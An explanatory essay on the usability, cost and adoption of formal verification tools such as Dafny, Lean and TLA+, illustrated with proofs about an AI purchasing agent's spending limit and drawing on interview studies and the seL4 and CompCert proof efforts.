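# Usability and the Adoption of Formal Methods in AI Safety Work

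## What formal methods ask of an engineer

Formal methods are techniques for stating mathematically what a computer system must do, and then checking by proof or exhaustive search that the system does it. The specification is the precise statement that the proof must establish. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a test runs the program on only a sample of inputs. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that researchers using Csmith, a tool that generates test programs for C compilers, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. They found none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Formal assurance, meaning confidence that rests on a checked proof or an exhaustive check, extends only as far as the proof and its stated assumptions, so it does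 not cover CompCert's unverified parts.

Few engineers use formal methods. Even most people who build medical devices and aircraft do without them, according to Wayne in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* Some AI safety researchers would like more engineers to use them, partly because AI now produces software faster than people can inspect it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks and that nobody formally verified.

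Whether formal methods tools are too hard to use depends on what using them involves, and a small example shows most of this. Suppose an AI agent buys things for a user who has set a spending limit of 10. The agent sends payment requests to a payment service, which is ordinary code that approves or refuses each one. The requirement is that total spending never exceeds the limit.

### The limit as a program

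An annotation-based verifier proves code correct automatically from conditions that the programmer writes into it. Dafny, F* and Verus are tools of this kind, and researchers call them auto-active because they sit between fully automatic and fully interactive proof. In Dafny, the payment service might look like this:

```
method Approve(requests: seq<nat>, spent: nat, limit: nat)
  returns (total: nat)
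  requires spent <= limit
  ensures total <= limit
{
  total := spent;
  for i := 0 to |requests|
    invariant total <= limit
  {
    if total + requests[i] <= limit {
      total := total + requests[i];
    }
  }
}
```

Most of this is plain programming. The function goes through a list of requests, approves each one that still fits under the limit, and returns the new total. Three lines are only for the verifier. The `requires` line is the precondition, which the caller must satisfy before calling the function. Here, spending so far must be within the limit. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the function must satisfy when it returns. The `invariant` line is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass of the loop.

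If the engineer deletes the invariant, the program behaves exactly as before and is still correct for every input, but Dafny rejects it with an error on the postcondition. For example, if the agent has already spent 6 and asks for 3 and then another 3, the service still approves the first request, which brings the total to 9, and refuses the second, which would bring it to 12.

The verifier needs the invariant because a loop may run any number of times, so it cannot follow the passes one by one. Instead, it analyses a single pass that stands for all of them. According to the Dafny project's FAQ, the verifier gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value at the top of the pass, and assumes nothing about those values except the invariant. With no invariant, `total` could be 400. The service would then refuse every request, leaving `total` at 400 and the postcondition false at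 the end. No real run reaches that state, but the annotations don't rule it out. Dafny does not infer loop invariants, so the user has to supply this one.

With the line restored, the proof splits into small steps. The invariant holds at the start because the precondition says that `spent` is within the limit. Each pass preserves it because the service either leaves the total unchanged or has just checked that the new total is within the limit. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition. Dafny passes steps like these to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. To prove that an approval is safe, the solver looks for numbers where `total + request` is both at most `limit` and greater than `limit`. No such numbers exist, so the step holds. On harder steps, the solver may run out of time or give up.

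The user writes code and annotations, and the tool returns either a success message or an error for a particular line. The error can be hard to interpret. The Dafny getting-started guide gives two main causes of a failed proof: the code and the specification disagree, or they agree but the tool could not prove it. The guide concedes that telling these apart can be difficult. Its example is an array search that is correct but fails verification until the user adds an invariant stating that the loop has already ruled out every earlier position. Adding this invariant produces a new error, because no invariant yet establishes that the index stays inside the array, and the user has to write a second invariant to fix the first.

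A success message can also mislead. A service that refused every request would still satisfy `total <= limit`. The guide gives a similar example, an absolute-value function whose postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, which a function that always returned 0 would satisfy. Specification validation means checking that the formal statement matches what people meant, and the verifier does not do this for them.

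### The same limit in a proof assistant

A proof assistant gives the user more freedom but requires more work. In Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user writes the payment function as a mathematical definition, states a theorem about it, and builds the proof. The theorem would be that for every list of requests and every starting amount within the limit, the final total is within the limit.

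The natural proof is by induction on the list. If there are no requests, the total is the starting amount, which we assumed is within the limit. If there is at least one, the service refuses or approves it, and in both cases the rest of the list begins from an amount within the limit. Applying the theorem to this shorter list completes the proof. Beginners can get stuck by fixing the starting amount at 6 before beginning the induction, because after one approval the rest of the list begins from 9, and the induction hypothesis covers only 6. The user has to find the general statement, much as the Dafny user had to find the invariant.

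In Lean, the user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, which can, for example, start an induction or split the proof into cases. Lean returns the goals that are still open, and the proof is complete when none remain. The tactics assemble a full proof object, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks. The Lean reference manual points out that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

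Ringer and colleagues consider a small proof-checking kernel a defining feature of a proof assistant, so they leave Dafny, which lacks one, out of their survey's main scope. To show how to get from a theorem to a running program, they define in Rocq what it means for a string to match a text pattern, write a matching function that carries a proof of its own correctness, and extract the function into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. They suggest testing the definition on strings that obviously do or don't match, which is a form of specification validation.

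### Two requests at once

The proofs above make the easily missed assumption that nothing else changes the total while the function runs. Suppose the agent works in parallel and two copies of the service run at the same time, each with one request for 3. Both start from a recorded total of 6, compute 6 + 3 = 9, and approve the request because 9 is under the limit of 10. Each copy satisfies its postcondition, but the user has now spent 12, which is over the limit.

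Model checkers are typically used to find errors like this. They are programs that explore every reachable state of a system description and report any state that breaks the specification. TLA+ is a common language for such descriptions. It is built on a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or next. The engineer would describe each request as two steps, a check and a payment, allow the steps of different requests to interleave, and state that the total is always at most 10. Learn TLA+'s *Conceptual Overview* works through an almost identical case, in which Alice has 6 dollars, makes transfers of 3 and 4 dollars at the same time, and ends with -1 dollars.

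Two requests with two steps each can interleave in six ways. In two of them one request finishes before the other begins, and the total stops at 9. In the other four, both checks happen before either payment, and the total reaches 12. The model checker needs to find only one of those four to report a violation. A tutorial for TLA+ shows what its standard checker, TLC, prints: the name of the broken condition, followed by a numbered list of states that leads to it. For the spending limit the list would amount to this:

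| Step | Event | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two requests for 3 are waiting | 6 |
| 1 | Request A passes the check: 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 |
| 2 | Request B passes the check: 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 |
| 3 | The service pays A | 9 |
| 4 | The service pays B | 12 |

A counterexample is a concrete sequence of steps, or an input, that breaks the specification. It is much more helpful than an error on a postcondition, and it also lets the engineer test a repair. Learn TLA+ notes that someone who adds a lock to a live system cannot easily tell whether the bug is gone or just rarer. In the model, the engineer merges the check and the payment into one uninterruptible step, runs the checker again, and finds that both remaining orderings of the steps end at 9.

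The engineer has to choose how many requests and what amounts to explore, because the possibilities are infinite. A check of three simultaneous requests will miss an error that needs eleven, although Learn TLA+ reports that most errors turn up at very small sizes. The number of cases also grows fast. Wayne calculates that three processes of four steps each can interleave in 34,650 ways, and that five possible starting states for each process raise the figure to over four million. The check also covers a description of the service rather than its code, and Wayne writes that most design languages have no automatic way to generate code from the description or to check existing code against it.

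### Five tasks, and three problems of another kind

The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular setting. Usability is therefore an outcome of use, and depends on the user, the goal and the setting as well as the product. Dafny may be usable for a verification researcher but not for a payments engineer with a tight deadline. ISO also includes learning and maintenance, so usability covers more than a pleasant interface.

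Usability in formal methods can usefully be divided into five tasks. The best source on how people manage these tasks in practice is *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), for which Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 users of proof assistants and annotation-based verifiers and analysed 29 of the interviews. The complaints are those of insiders, since 17 of the 30 develop tools that they use.

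The engineer must first learn the tool, including why a loop needs an invariant, which tactic to try, and how to read temporal logic. Nineteen of the 29 said that verification takes a lot of expertise and that this hinders adoption. However, learning the tool also involves learning the theory behind it, and researchers struggle to separate the two. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a guide to running studies in this area, warns that a person who fails with a model checker may be struggling with the underlying logic. It recommends teaching participants the theory and testing them on it before evaluating the tool.

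The engineer then has to express the requirement formally. Translating "Never spend more than 10" into `ensures total <= limit` is quick, but the engineer still has to notice that a program that refuses every payment would satisfy this condition, and decide whether a pending payment counts as spent. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called getting the intent out of one's head and into a formal statement "the bottleneck".

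The tools in our example differ most in how easy it is to understand a failure. The model checker returned four steps that anyone on the team could follow, while the verifier returned an error on a correct program. Interviewees described not knowing whether the problem was in the tool, the solver or their own code, and ten of the 29 singled out counterexamples as useful for debugging.

When software changes, its proofs have to change too. If the company replaces the single limit with separate limits for travel and food, someone has to rewrite the conditions and get the proof to pass again. Twelve interviewees raised this work, called proof maintenance. A more irritating version is proof instability, where a proof that used to pass fails after an edit that should not affect it. Donaldson (2026), looking back on a career spent partly in formal methods, says that renaming identifiers and reordering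 assertions can cause this.

Last, the tool has to fit into existing work. The payment service may be part of a large Java program that uses continuous integration, which runs automatic checks each time a developer submits a code change. Developers there will soon stop using a verifier that requires a new language or takes an hour to run. One interviewee reported that engineering teams objected that "No human would write this," so they refused to accept automatically generated code into their repository.

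Three obstacles distinct from usability are often called usability problems. One is cost. It overlaps with usability, since ISO includes time, effort and money in efficiency, and a tool that is hard to use costs more to use. But if a team could prove that the spending limit holds in an afternoon and still declined because refunding the occasional overspend is cheaper, no improvement to the tool would change its decision. Ten of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees mentioned costs and benefits when they discussed barriers to adoption.

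The algorithms also have limits. A better display does not reduce the number of states that a model checker must explore, and Donaldson stresses that many questions about programs with unbounded data are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer all of them. Instability is partly an algorithmic limit, because the solver relies on incomplete heuristics, and partly a usability problem, because the solver gives the user no hint about what to change.

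The third is whether anyone can state the requirement at all. A spending limit is easy to state because it is a number, but an engineer would struggle to specify "buy only what the user would have wanted" in any notation. Eleven of the 29 interviewees said that verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of little use without them.

### What an AI developer might want to prove

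So far the proofs have concerned the payment service, which is ordinary software around a model. `Approve` is correct for every list of requests, so it is correct whatever requests the model sends, even if a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, though the attacker could still spend the full 10. Donaldson and collaborators have begun Keystone, a more ambitious project of the same type, to build formally verified software for running language models. Its specification is unusually clean. A language model computes its next token, or piece of text, as a definite mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens, and the fast serving code has to compute that same function. A finished proof would guarantee that the server runs the model faithfully, but not that the model's output is any good.

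A developer might instead want to prove something about the neural network itself, for example that no input text will ever lead it to request a purchase that the user did not ask for. The network has no `Approve` function to annotate, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training, not from steps an engineer wrote down. The specification is also hard to write. Wayne's example is the requirement that a program "should distinguish parks from birds", which one can explain to a person with a stack of pictures but cannot easily express in mathematics.

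The remaining target is the system's effects in the world, which here means proving that the agent's purchases do not harm the user or anyone else. Such a proof would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and would be only as reliable as that model. There is also a dispute over whether anyone can specify harm. Some funders want to push in this direction. In a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann (2026) aims to expand AI-enabled modelling and verification, and expects the gap between producing work and verifying it to become pressing in science, engineering and decision making as well as in software.

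### Four explanations for low adoption

There are four main views about why so few engineers use these methods, or about what would change that.

The usability view is that the tools make the five tasks too hard, and that more engineers would prove properties of their systems with better tools.

On the cost view, most teams are right not to use formal methods because, as Wayne argues, tests and types get software most of the way to correct for far less money.

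According to the missing-specification view, people cannot say precisely enough what they want, especially from AI systems, so even a perfect tool would have no property to prove.

The AI view is that AI will soon write the proofs, and that human difficulty in writing them will then matter much less. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) applies this view to software in general, and Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* applies it to safety.

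## The view that hard-to-use tools keep engineers away

Proponents of the usability view argue that even people who know how to prove programs correct, and want to, lose much of their time to their tools. Ordinary engineers have less training and tighter deadlines, so on this view they will give up sooner or never start. Researchers have collected plenty of evidence about the skilled users by interviewing them, watching them work and logging their edits. The claim about ordinary engineers is an inference from that evidence.

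### What experienced users complain about

Brugger and colleagues approached 56 people with experience of verification, and 30 of them, from 17 institutions, took part in interviews of about an hour. The interviewers asked about a success and a failed proof before moving on to general questions, including what keeps verification from spreading. Nine interviewees worked in industry, but 27 of the 30 conversations covered industrial projects. The researchers left out one interview because the participant had too little experience, then labelled passages in the other 29 transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. The main difficulties were these:

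| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Tools are slow | 16 |
| Non-experts are hard to talk to about verification | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Tools have a steep learning curve | 12 |
| The proof itself is hard to carry out | 12 |
| Proofs need maintenance as software changes | 12 |
| Tools automate too little | 10 |
| Automatic tools are black boxes | 9 |
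| Proofs are unstable | 8 |

The figures count the people who raised each subject in an open conversation. Nobody ranked the difficulties, so the gap between 16 and 12 means little.

Slow tools are a problem because proving involves a lot of trial and error, and the user has to wait for a response to each attempt. One interviewee gets annoyed after ten seconds. Another called it "unbearable" to wait more than 30 seconds for meaningful feedback.

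Ten interviewees wanted more automation, but users of automatic tools also complained about the automation they had. Brugger and colleagues call it "both a blessing and a curse". The SMT solver spares the user from writing out a proof when it succeeds, but when it fails, the user has no partial proof to inspect and can influence the solver only indirectly, by adding an assertion, breaking a lemma into parts or hiding facts that might hinder it. Seven users of automatic tools said they had to guide the solver in this way. One said that a solver with too many facts to handle can fail to prove that one plus one equals two.

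This complaint is at least a decade old. Beckert, Grebing and Böhl (2014), in *How to Put Usability into Focus*, ran two group discussions, one with seven users of KeY, a verification system for Java programs, and one with five users of Isabelle. Most were master's or PhD students who had used the tool for a thesis. Participants could lose track of a proof after an automatic step, because the tool sometimes didn't show which rules it had applied and left them with a proof state unlike the last one they had seen. Some switched to a text editor to work out where they were in the proof. The sample was small, but users of newer tools still describe the same problem.

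### Why a failed proof is hard to diagnose

*On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of what happens when automation fails. It reports interviews with 14 experienced Dafny users, each of whom had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines. One of them described a less experienced user who was trying to verify a very short function. The function takes a price of at least 0 and a percentage between 0 and 100, divides the percentage by 100, and multiplies the price by the result. The postcondition requires only that the output not be negative.

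The function satisfies this condition for every allowed input, but Dafny rejected it. The error message gave the location and the condition that Dafny could not prove, with no reason. At least four different situations can lie behind a failure like this, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What it would mean for this function | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| The code is wrong | It subtracts the percentage from the price, so a price of 5 and 10 percent give -5 | Fix the code |
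| The specification is wrong | The precondition allows negative percentages, so the result can be negative | Fix the conditions |
| A hint is missing | Everything is correct, but the solver does not find one step of the argument | Add an assertion |
| The solver ran out of time | Everything is correct, but the search was too long | Simplify or split the proof |

The actual cause was a missing hint. The solver had not established that multiplying two non-negative numbers gives a non-negative number.

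A failed proof is ambiguous because of how these tools use a solver. The proof is complete only if the solver establishes that no values satisfy the precondition and break the postcondition. The solver may instead produce values that look like a violation, but they may be consistent only with the facts it has derived so far and impossible in the real program. It may also give up, which leaves the user not knowing whether a violation exists. Multiplying two variables requires non-linear arithmetic, where the solver relies on heuristics that sometimes fail on elementary statements. A timeout usually produces its own message, but the solver can time out on a true condition as well as a false one, so the user can't tell from the message which it was.

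Only one of the 14 users in the study by Mugnier and colleagues reported using Dafny's counterexamples, though these ought to help. That user found it took experience to tell a genuine counterexample from one that appears because the solver has too little information. The model checker's trace of two simultaneous payments did not have this problem, because every step in it was possible in the model.

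All 14 participants debug by adding assertions or loop invariants, much as a programmer adds print statements. The inexperienced user, for example, asserted that the factor lay between 0 and 1, guessing that Dafny hadn't inferred this. The assertion didn't help, because Dafny needed one about the product. Another technique is to tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof. If the rest then passes, that fact was the missing one, and the user has to prove it. One participant recalled a point in a proof that needed 50 assertions. Two professors in the group said the real difficulty is mentally tracking which facts Dafny has available at each point. A beginner added that unclear errors can lead people to mistrust the tool.

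### Why a proof that passed can stop passing

Proof instability arises from the same search. Dafny translates a method into a solver query that contains the method's own code and conditions, along with many definitions and lemmas from the surrounding file. Many of these facts are general statements that begin with "for every". Suppose the payment service keeps a ledger, and the file contains this rule: for every *i*, the total after payment *i* + 1 equals the total after payment *i* plus the amount of payment *i* + 1.

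The solver can't try every value of *i*, so it looks for expressions in the query that match part of the rule. If the query mentions the total after payment 3, the solver may set *i* to 3. This produces a fact about the total after payment 4, which also matches the rule. The solver then sets *i* to 4, then 5, and can continue indefinitely.

The fact that would complete the proof may be among these instances or may come from a different rule. Whether the solver reaches it in time depends on the search order, which can change when someone renames a variable or reorders assertions. If a colleague adds another general fact to the file, the solver has more expressions to match and may spend its time on those. Verification can then fail even though the theorem is still true and the earlier proof is still valid, because the verifier normally searches for a proof again instead of checking a stored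 one.

Proof assistants have less of this problem because the user's script records the steps. Their proofs also break, but often for a reason the user can find, such as a renamed lemma.

Four of the Dafny users told Mugnier and colleagues that a new version of Dafny, a different solver or even a different machine could break a proof. One spent a month restructuring proofs that had become too fragile. Another described going back to finished work as "soul crushing". They blamed very large queries, "for every" statements, and frame conditions, which state what code leaves unchanged. Three participants had never had this problem, probably because their proofs were simple. Instability therefore affects the most advanced users most. One of them doubted whether the proofs would still work if the project doubled in size.

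Most of the remedies involve giving up some automation. Users hide definitions that a proof doesn't need, split large lemmas, and write out steps that the solver could probably find. Some set a low limit on the solver's effort so that a fragile proof fails early, though two of them had to keep raising it. One participant wants Dafny to be "as stupid as possible" for this reason. Annotation-based verifiers are supposed to be easier than proof assistants because the solver does the routine work, but on a large project experienced users deliberately do some of that work themselves.

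Several participants, however, found verified code easier to change, because the verifier showed at once what a change had broken. They made optimisations that they would otherwise have considered too risky, and two used proofs to remove redundant runtime checks. This seems to conflict with the complaints about maintenance that Brugger and colleagues collected, but the two groups may have been thinking of different kinds of change. An optimisation leaves the specification unchanged, so the old conditions can still catch mistakes, whereas a new feature usually changes the specification, and then the proofs need work as well.

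### Watching people prove

Interviewees may misremember, or recall only the worst days. For *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025) instead observed 15 Rocq users and 15 Lean users for about an hour each as they did their own work, shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. The sessions and follow-up interviews produced about 43 hours of recordings.

Eighteen of the 30 participants knew which step they wanted to take but struggled to express it in a form the proof assistant would accept. One Lean user wanted to split a proof into cases by the length of a list and wrote `cases p.length`. Lean split the proof but didn't keep the information about which length went with each case, leaving a goal the user could not prove. Writing `cases h : p.length` would have kept that information, but the user didn't know this and found another approach.

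Another participant, working in Rocq, needed to replace *n* - 0 with *n*. The participant took four attempts to find a command that would make the replacement, and five more to find one that would prove the two expressions equal. This took little more than a minute, but only an experienced user would have known which commands to try. Nobody reading the same proof on paper would notice this step.

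Eleven participants complained about an error message during the session. In one case, a goal and a lemma looked identical on the screen, but Rocq failed to apply the lemma. It had converted true-or-false values into logical statements in two incompatible ways, and the display did not show the difference.

Rocq and Lean show users which facts are available, a feature that some Dafny users envied, but the display can be hard to use. One Rocq user had 44 lines of variables and assumptions on screen and needed only a few of them. Others struggled to unfold definitions far enough to expose the relevant detail without making the goal too long to read. Finding a known fact can also be slow. One Lean user searched for 15 minutes before concluding that the lemma they wanted was not yet in Lean's mathematical library. Another participant estimated that they spent half their time working out why Rocq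 would not do something obvious.

However, some of the time users spend on failed proofs is useful. Fourteen of the 30 realised partway through a proof that they should change the statement they were trying to prove. Two of them reached a case where the remaining goal was "False", went back, and found mistakes in their lemmas.

An earlier study found the same habit over a longer period. In *REPLICA*, Ringer, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues (2020) recorded the commands of a small group of Coq users (eight, according to Shi and colleagues) for a month, collecting enough data to reconstruct hundreds of sessions. According to Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, more than 75% of the proof attempts in that study required changes to the initial definitions or specifications. A better tool might help people find such mistakes sooner, but they would still have to decide what they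 meant to prove.

Jain and colleagues logged every edit and verifier call made by eight experts at Microsoft Research, four working in F* and four in Verus. Six of the eight maintain or design these languages. Each received two short programming tasks, such as checking whether one list appears inside another, and one person did a third. Binary search, an exercise from both languages' tutorials, took an average of 45 minutes in F*. It took 12 minutes in Verus, but those participants were given a finished implementation and had to write only the specification and proof. Three attempts failed, two because the participant ran out of time.

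The Verus users called the verifier about nine times a minute on average, a figure that includes every save because saving a file triggers a check. One participant gave clearer evidence of difficulty, reporting that they spent most of a task on what seemed a simple property of part of a list. They had the right idea for some time, but had written it in a form that did not suit the solver, and the proof passed immediately when they rewrote the invariant as a direct "for all" statement.

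How people work also matters. Participants who wrote more of the specification early and kept few errors outstanding tended to finish faster than those who checked constantly and patched errors as they appeared. The groups were tiny, though, and the fastest Verus group was a single session. The experts also lacked their usual tool setup, which probably slowed them down. Even so, a group made up largely of a language's maintainers and designers can fail to finish a small proof in a session, so it is hard to blame the difficulty on lack of training.

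### What larger surveys add

The best-known survey on formal methods is *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020), which gathered 216 responses from professionals in industry and academia, mostly in Europe and North America. Overall, respondents considered formal methods useful but hard to use.

This result appears to fit the usability view, but the way they reached it makes it less decisive. They used the technology acceptance model, a psychological model in which perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use together predict whether people intend to adopt a tool. They didn't ask about either directly. Instead, they inferred usefulness by comparing respondents' past use of formal methods with their intended use, and ease of use from how difficult respondents considered a list of known obstacles. Scalability, skills and education stood out among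 these obstacles, but scalability is partly a limit of the algorithms, and a shortage of courses isn't a defect of any tool.

The result also poses a problem for the usability view, because respondents intended to use formal methods more than before even though they considered them hard to use. If difficulty were decisive, one would expect it to lower their intentions. Difficulty may matter later, when people try to act on those intentions, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that. Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that their findings agree closely with those of Austin and Parkin, who surveyed industry in the early 1990s. Either the tools remained hard to use for a quarter of a century, or something else was holding adoption back throughout.

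Brugger and colleagues summarise the main obstacles identified in a 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues as lack of expertise, tool usability and performance, which closely matches their own list. This is useful confirmation, but the survey's respondents were also formal methods experts.

*ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a different group, 36 developers and 12 auditors of zero-knowledge proof systems. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is unrelated to the machine-checked proofs discussed so far. Blockchains use these systems to protect billions of dollars, and a subtle mistake can let an attacker forge money. The researchers chose respondents because they worked on such systems, whether or not they used formal methods,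 so the survey is a reasonable place to look for engineers who have a strong reason to want better assurance and no prior loyalty to the tools.

The respondents found advanced security tools useful but laborious to integrate, because the tools often need a project-specific specification and someone to check the results by hand. They wanted clearer reports, clearer guarantees and less integration work. 85% of the developers and 83% of the auditors used language models interactively, so these engineers were willing to adopt a new kind of tool, and the one that spread among them needs very little setup.

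The specialised tools were hard to use, but they also missed most of the bugs in a test on real vulnerabilities. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six automatic tools, some of them based on formal verification. Together, the tools found 32 of 70 bugs when the researchers isolated the faulty code, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects. Errors, timeouts and incompatibility with the project's code caused part of the drop. A crash on a real codebase is a usability problem, but a clean report on code with a serious bug means the tool doesn't work well enough. The survey is also small, as the researchers contacted 200 people, mainly through personal channels, and 48 replied.

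### Who the studies leave out

Almost all the other evidence comes from people who already use formal methods, including the 17 tool developers among the 30 people whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed. Mugnier and colleagues recruited participants partly through the maintainers of Dafny and had no complete novices. Shi and colleagues deliberately excluded students doing homework, and all 15 of their Lean users formalise mathematics, which is quite different from checking a payment service. The larger sample in the Coq Community Survey 2022 doesn't solve the problem, because it was also a survey of users. Casanueva Artís, Falleri and colleagues received 466 responses, which made it the largest survey of users of any proof assistant at the time.

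This selection can bias the evidence in either direction. It may make the tools look easier than they are, because those who found them hardest have left. Loop invariants may be an example. Any beginner with Dafny will get stuck on a missing one within hours, yet only two of the 29 interviewees in the study by Brugger and colleagues mentioned them as a challenge. Most of the interviewees had presumably learned to write invariants long ago and now worry about slow solvers and unstable proofs.

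But selection may also make usability look more important than it is. People who persist with a proof assistant usually have a reason to, such as a doctoral thesis or a cryptographic library that many companies depend on. They are already convinced that the proof is worth having, so their complaints are about the tool. Surveying them can identify problems worth fixing, but it can't explain why most engineers don't use proof assistants. Tool developers may put even more weight on usability, since defects in tools are what they know best and can fix.

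The studies contain a few indirect accounts of people who gave up. One interviewee in the study by Brugger and colleagues described engineers who try verification, run into a barrier because the tools are immature, and return to their familiar way of working. This fits the usability view, but it is one insider's account of other people's decisions.

Mugnier and colleagues offer a more useful comparison, because their participants came to Dafny from both formal methods and software engineering. Those with a background in formal methods appreciated its simplicity, and one reported learning it "on the fly". Those with a background in software engineering, who most resemble the engineers the field would like to attract, complained of a steep learning curve. Some of them also struggled to see the value of the effort involved. An easier tool would reduce the effort, but that might not be enough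 for someone who doubts that the proof is worth having.

A more direct test would offer a verification tool to a large group of engineers, record who declines it, and follow the rest to see who stops using it and when. If most people declined before opening the tool, bad error messages could hardly be the immediate reason, although the tool's reputation might be. If most started and then stopped at their first unexplained failure, that would be the evidence the usability view now lacks. None of these studies followed people this way.

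The interviews also describe a way of working that is changing. Mugnier and colleagues finished theirs in March 2025, and eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed were still looking forward to AI that could write specifications and proofs. By September 2026, a contributor to the blog of Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, had reported that language models repaired proofs after changes to the code. When a model concluded that something could not be proved, it produced counterexamples and explained them, and the contributor could ask further questions. This was one project, and the contributor already knew how to write proofs, but it concerns two of the worst complaints in the interviews, unexplained failures and proofs that break after an edit.

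Experienced users also consider things other than difficulty. When Brugger and colleagues asked when verification is useful, 22 of the 29 pointed to how critical the software is. No single problem with the tools was raised by as many people.

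## The view that cost and incentives decide, and what aerospace shows

On the cost view, whether a proof is worth attempting depends on how much a mistake would cost, which rises with how critical the software is. Proponents can accept that the tools are hard to use, because they think most teams would be right to decline even tools that were easy to use. If they are right, we would expect engineers to adopt formal methods wherever someone rewards proof, even when the tools are awkward. Aerospace is a good place to check this, because certification makes testing very expensive and certifiers can accept proof in place of some of it.

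### The case that proof seldom pays

Wayne prefers tests and types for most software because he treats correctness as a matter of degree, and getting a program from 90 to 99% correct is much easier than getting it from 99 to 100%. His example of fast verification is IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of verified Dafny code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. He contrasts it with Cleanroom, which relies on documentation, flow analysis and code review instead of proofs. He says Cleanroom leaves less than one bug per thousand lines and that teams using it deliver at least as fast as others, though he warns readers to be sceptical of the figures, most of which come from one book. A team with a fixed budget may gain more by improving its product's interface than by removing the last 1% of bugs.

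His argument concerns full proofs of code. He thinks partial proofs can be worth the effort, for example a proof that a function never writes outside its array. He is also enthusiastic about model checking designs, which needs no proof, and he discloses that he runs TLA+ workshops for a living. Yet he finds that programmers rarely check designs either, because "people just don't see the point". They distrust anything that is not code and believe that pseudocode and tests are enough. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the cost view, since checking a design takes less work than fully proving code. Proponents have to count the benefit people expect, which may be much smaller than the benefit they would get.

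The classic attack on program proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), predates all of these tools and is mainly about trust. It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it elsewhere, and that nobody would do that with a 20,000-line verification of a program. The paper also argued about cost, noting that specifications of real systems are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates) and can change daily. Because changing one line can wreck a program, De Millo and colleagues saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than starting again. Engineers build reliable bridges and aircraft without demanding perfection, and they thought programmers who demanded it were wasting their effort.

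Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked them in *Letter to the Editor* for explaining "why I should not look for development of formal proof". User studies of proof tools leave out people like Pomerantz, who decided against proof without trying a tool.

Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, also replied, in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). In a note on the letter, he writes that the three critics made excellent observations but compared a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with a kind of verification that only naive advocates believed in.

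Parts of the critique are out of date. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that nobody had verified a working system, which is no longer true. They also assumed that people would have to read the proofs, but a proof assistant's kernel now checks them. Their argument about change has held up better, and the team behind one of the best-known verified systems has published figures relevant to it.

### What two large proofs cost

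The system is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part that runs with full access to the hardware. Klein and colleagues (2009) spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing it, then about 20 person-years proving in Isabelle that the C code behaves as its specification says. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The refinement proofs show that each more detailed version of the kernel does only what the more abstract version allows. They have about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

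CompCert has a lower ratio of proof to code. Donaldson reports that 32,000 of its 42,000 lines of Rocq are proof, or more than five lines of proof for each line of the compiler.

The seL4 team found 144 defects in its C code through verification, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before that stage of verification began in earnest. Most had simple causes such as typing mistakes, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

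Klein and colleagues also recorded what happened to the proof when the kernel changed:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation that leaves behaviour the same | Small | Low, and roughly proportional to the change |
| New system call that batches existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
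| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row shows how a small edit can require a lot of new proof work. A capability is a token that lets a program use some resource. The edit added reply capabilities, single-use tokens for answering a message, which the kernel creates and deletes on the fly. The existing proof relied on strict conditions for creating and deleting capabilities, so the new kind broke several invariants. Whenever the team altered an invariant, it had to prove again that every operation in the kernel preserved it. This took 17% of the original proof effort. De Millo and colleagues were therefore wrong to expect that verifying a changed program would be as hard as starting again, but they were right that the effort can be far out of proportion to the edit.

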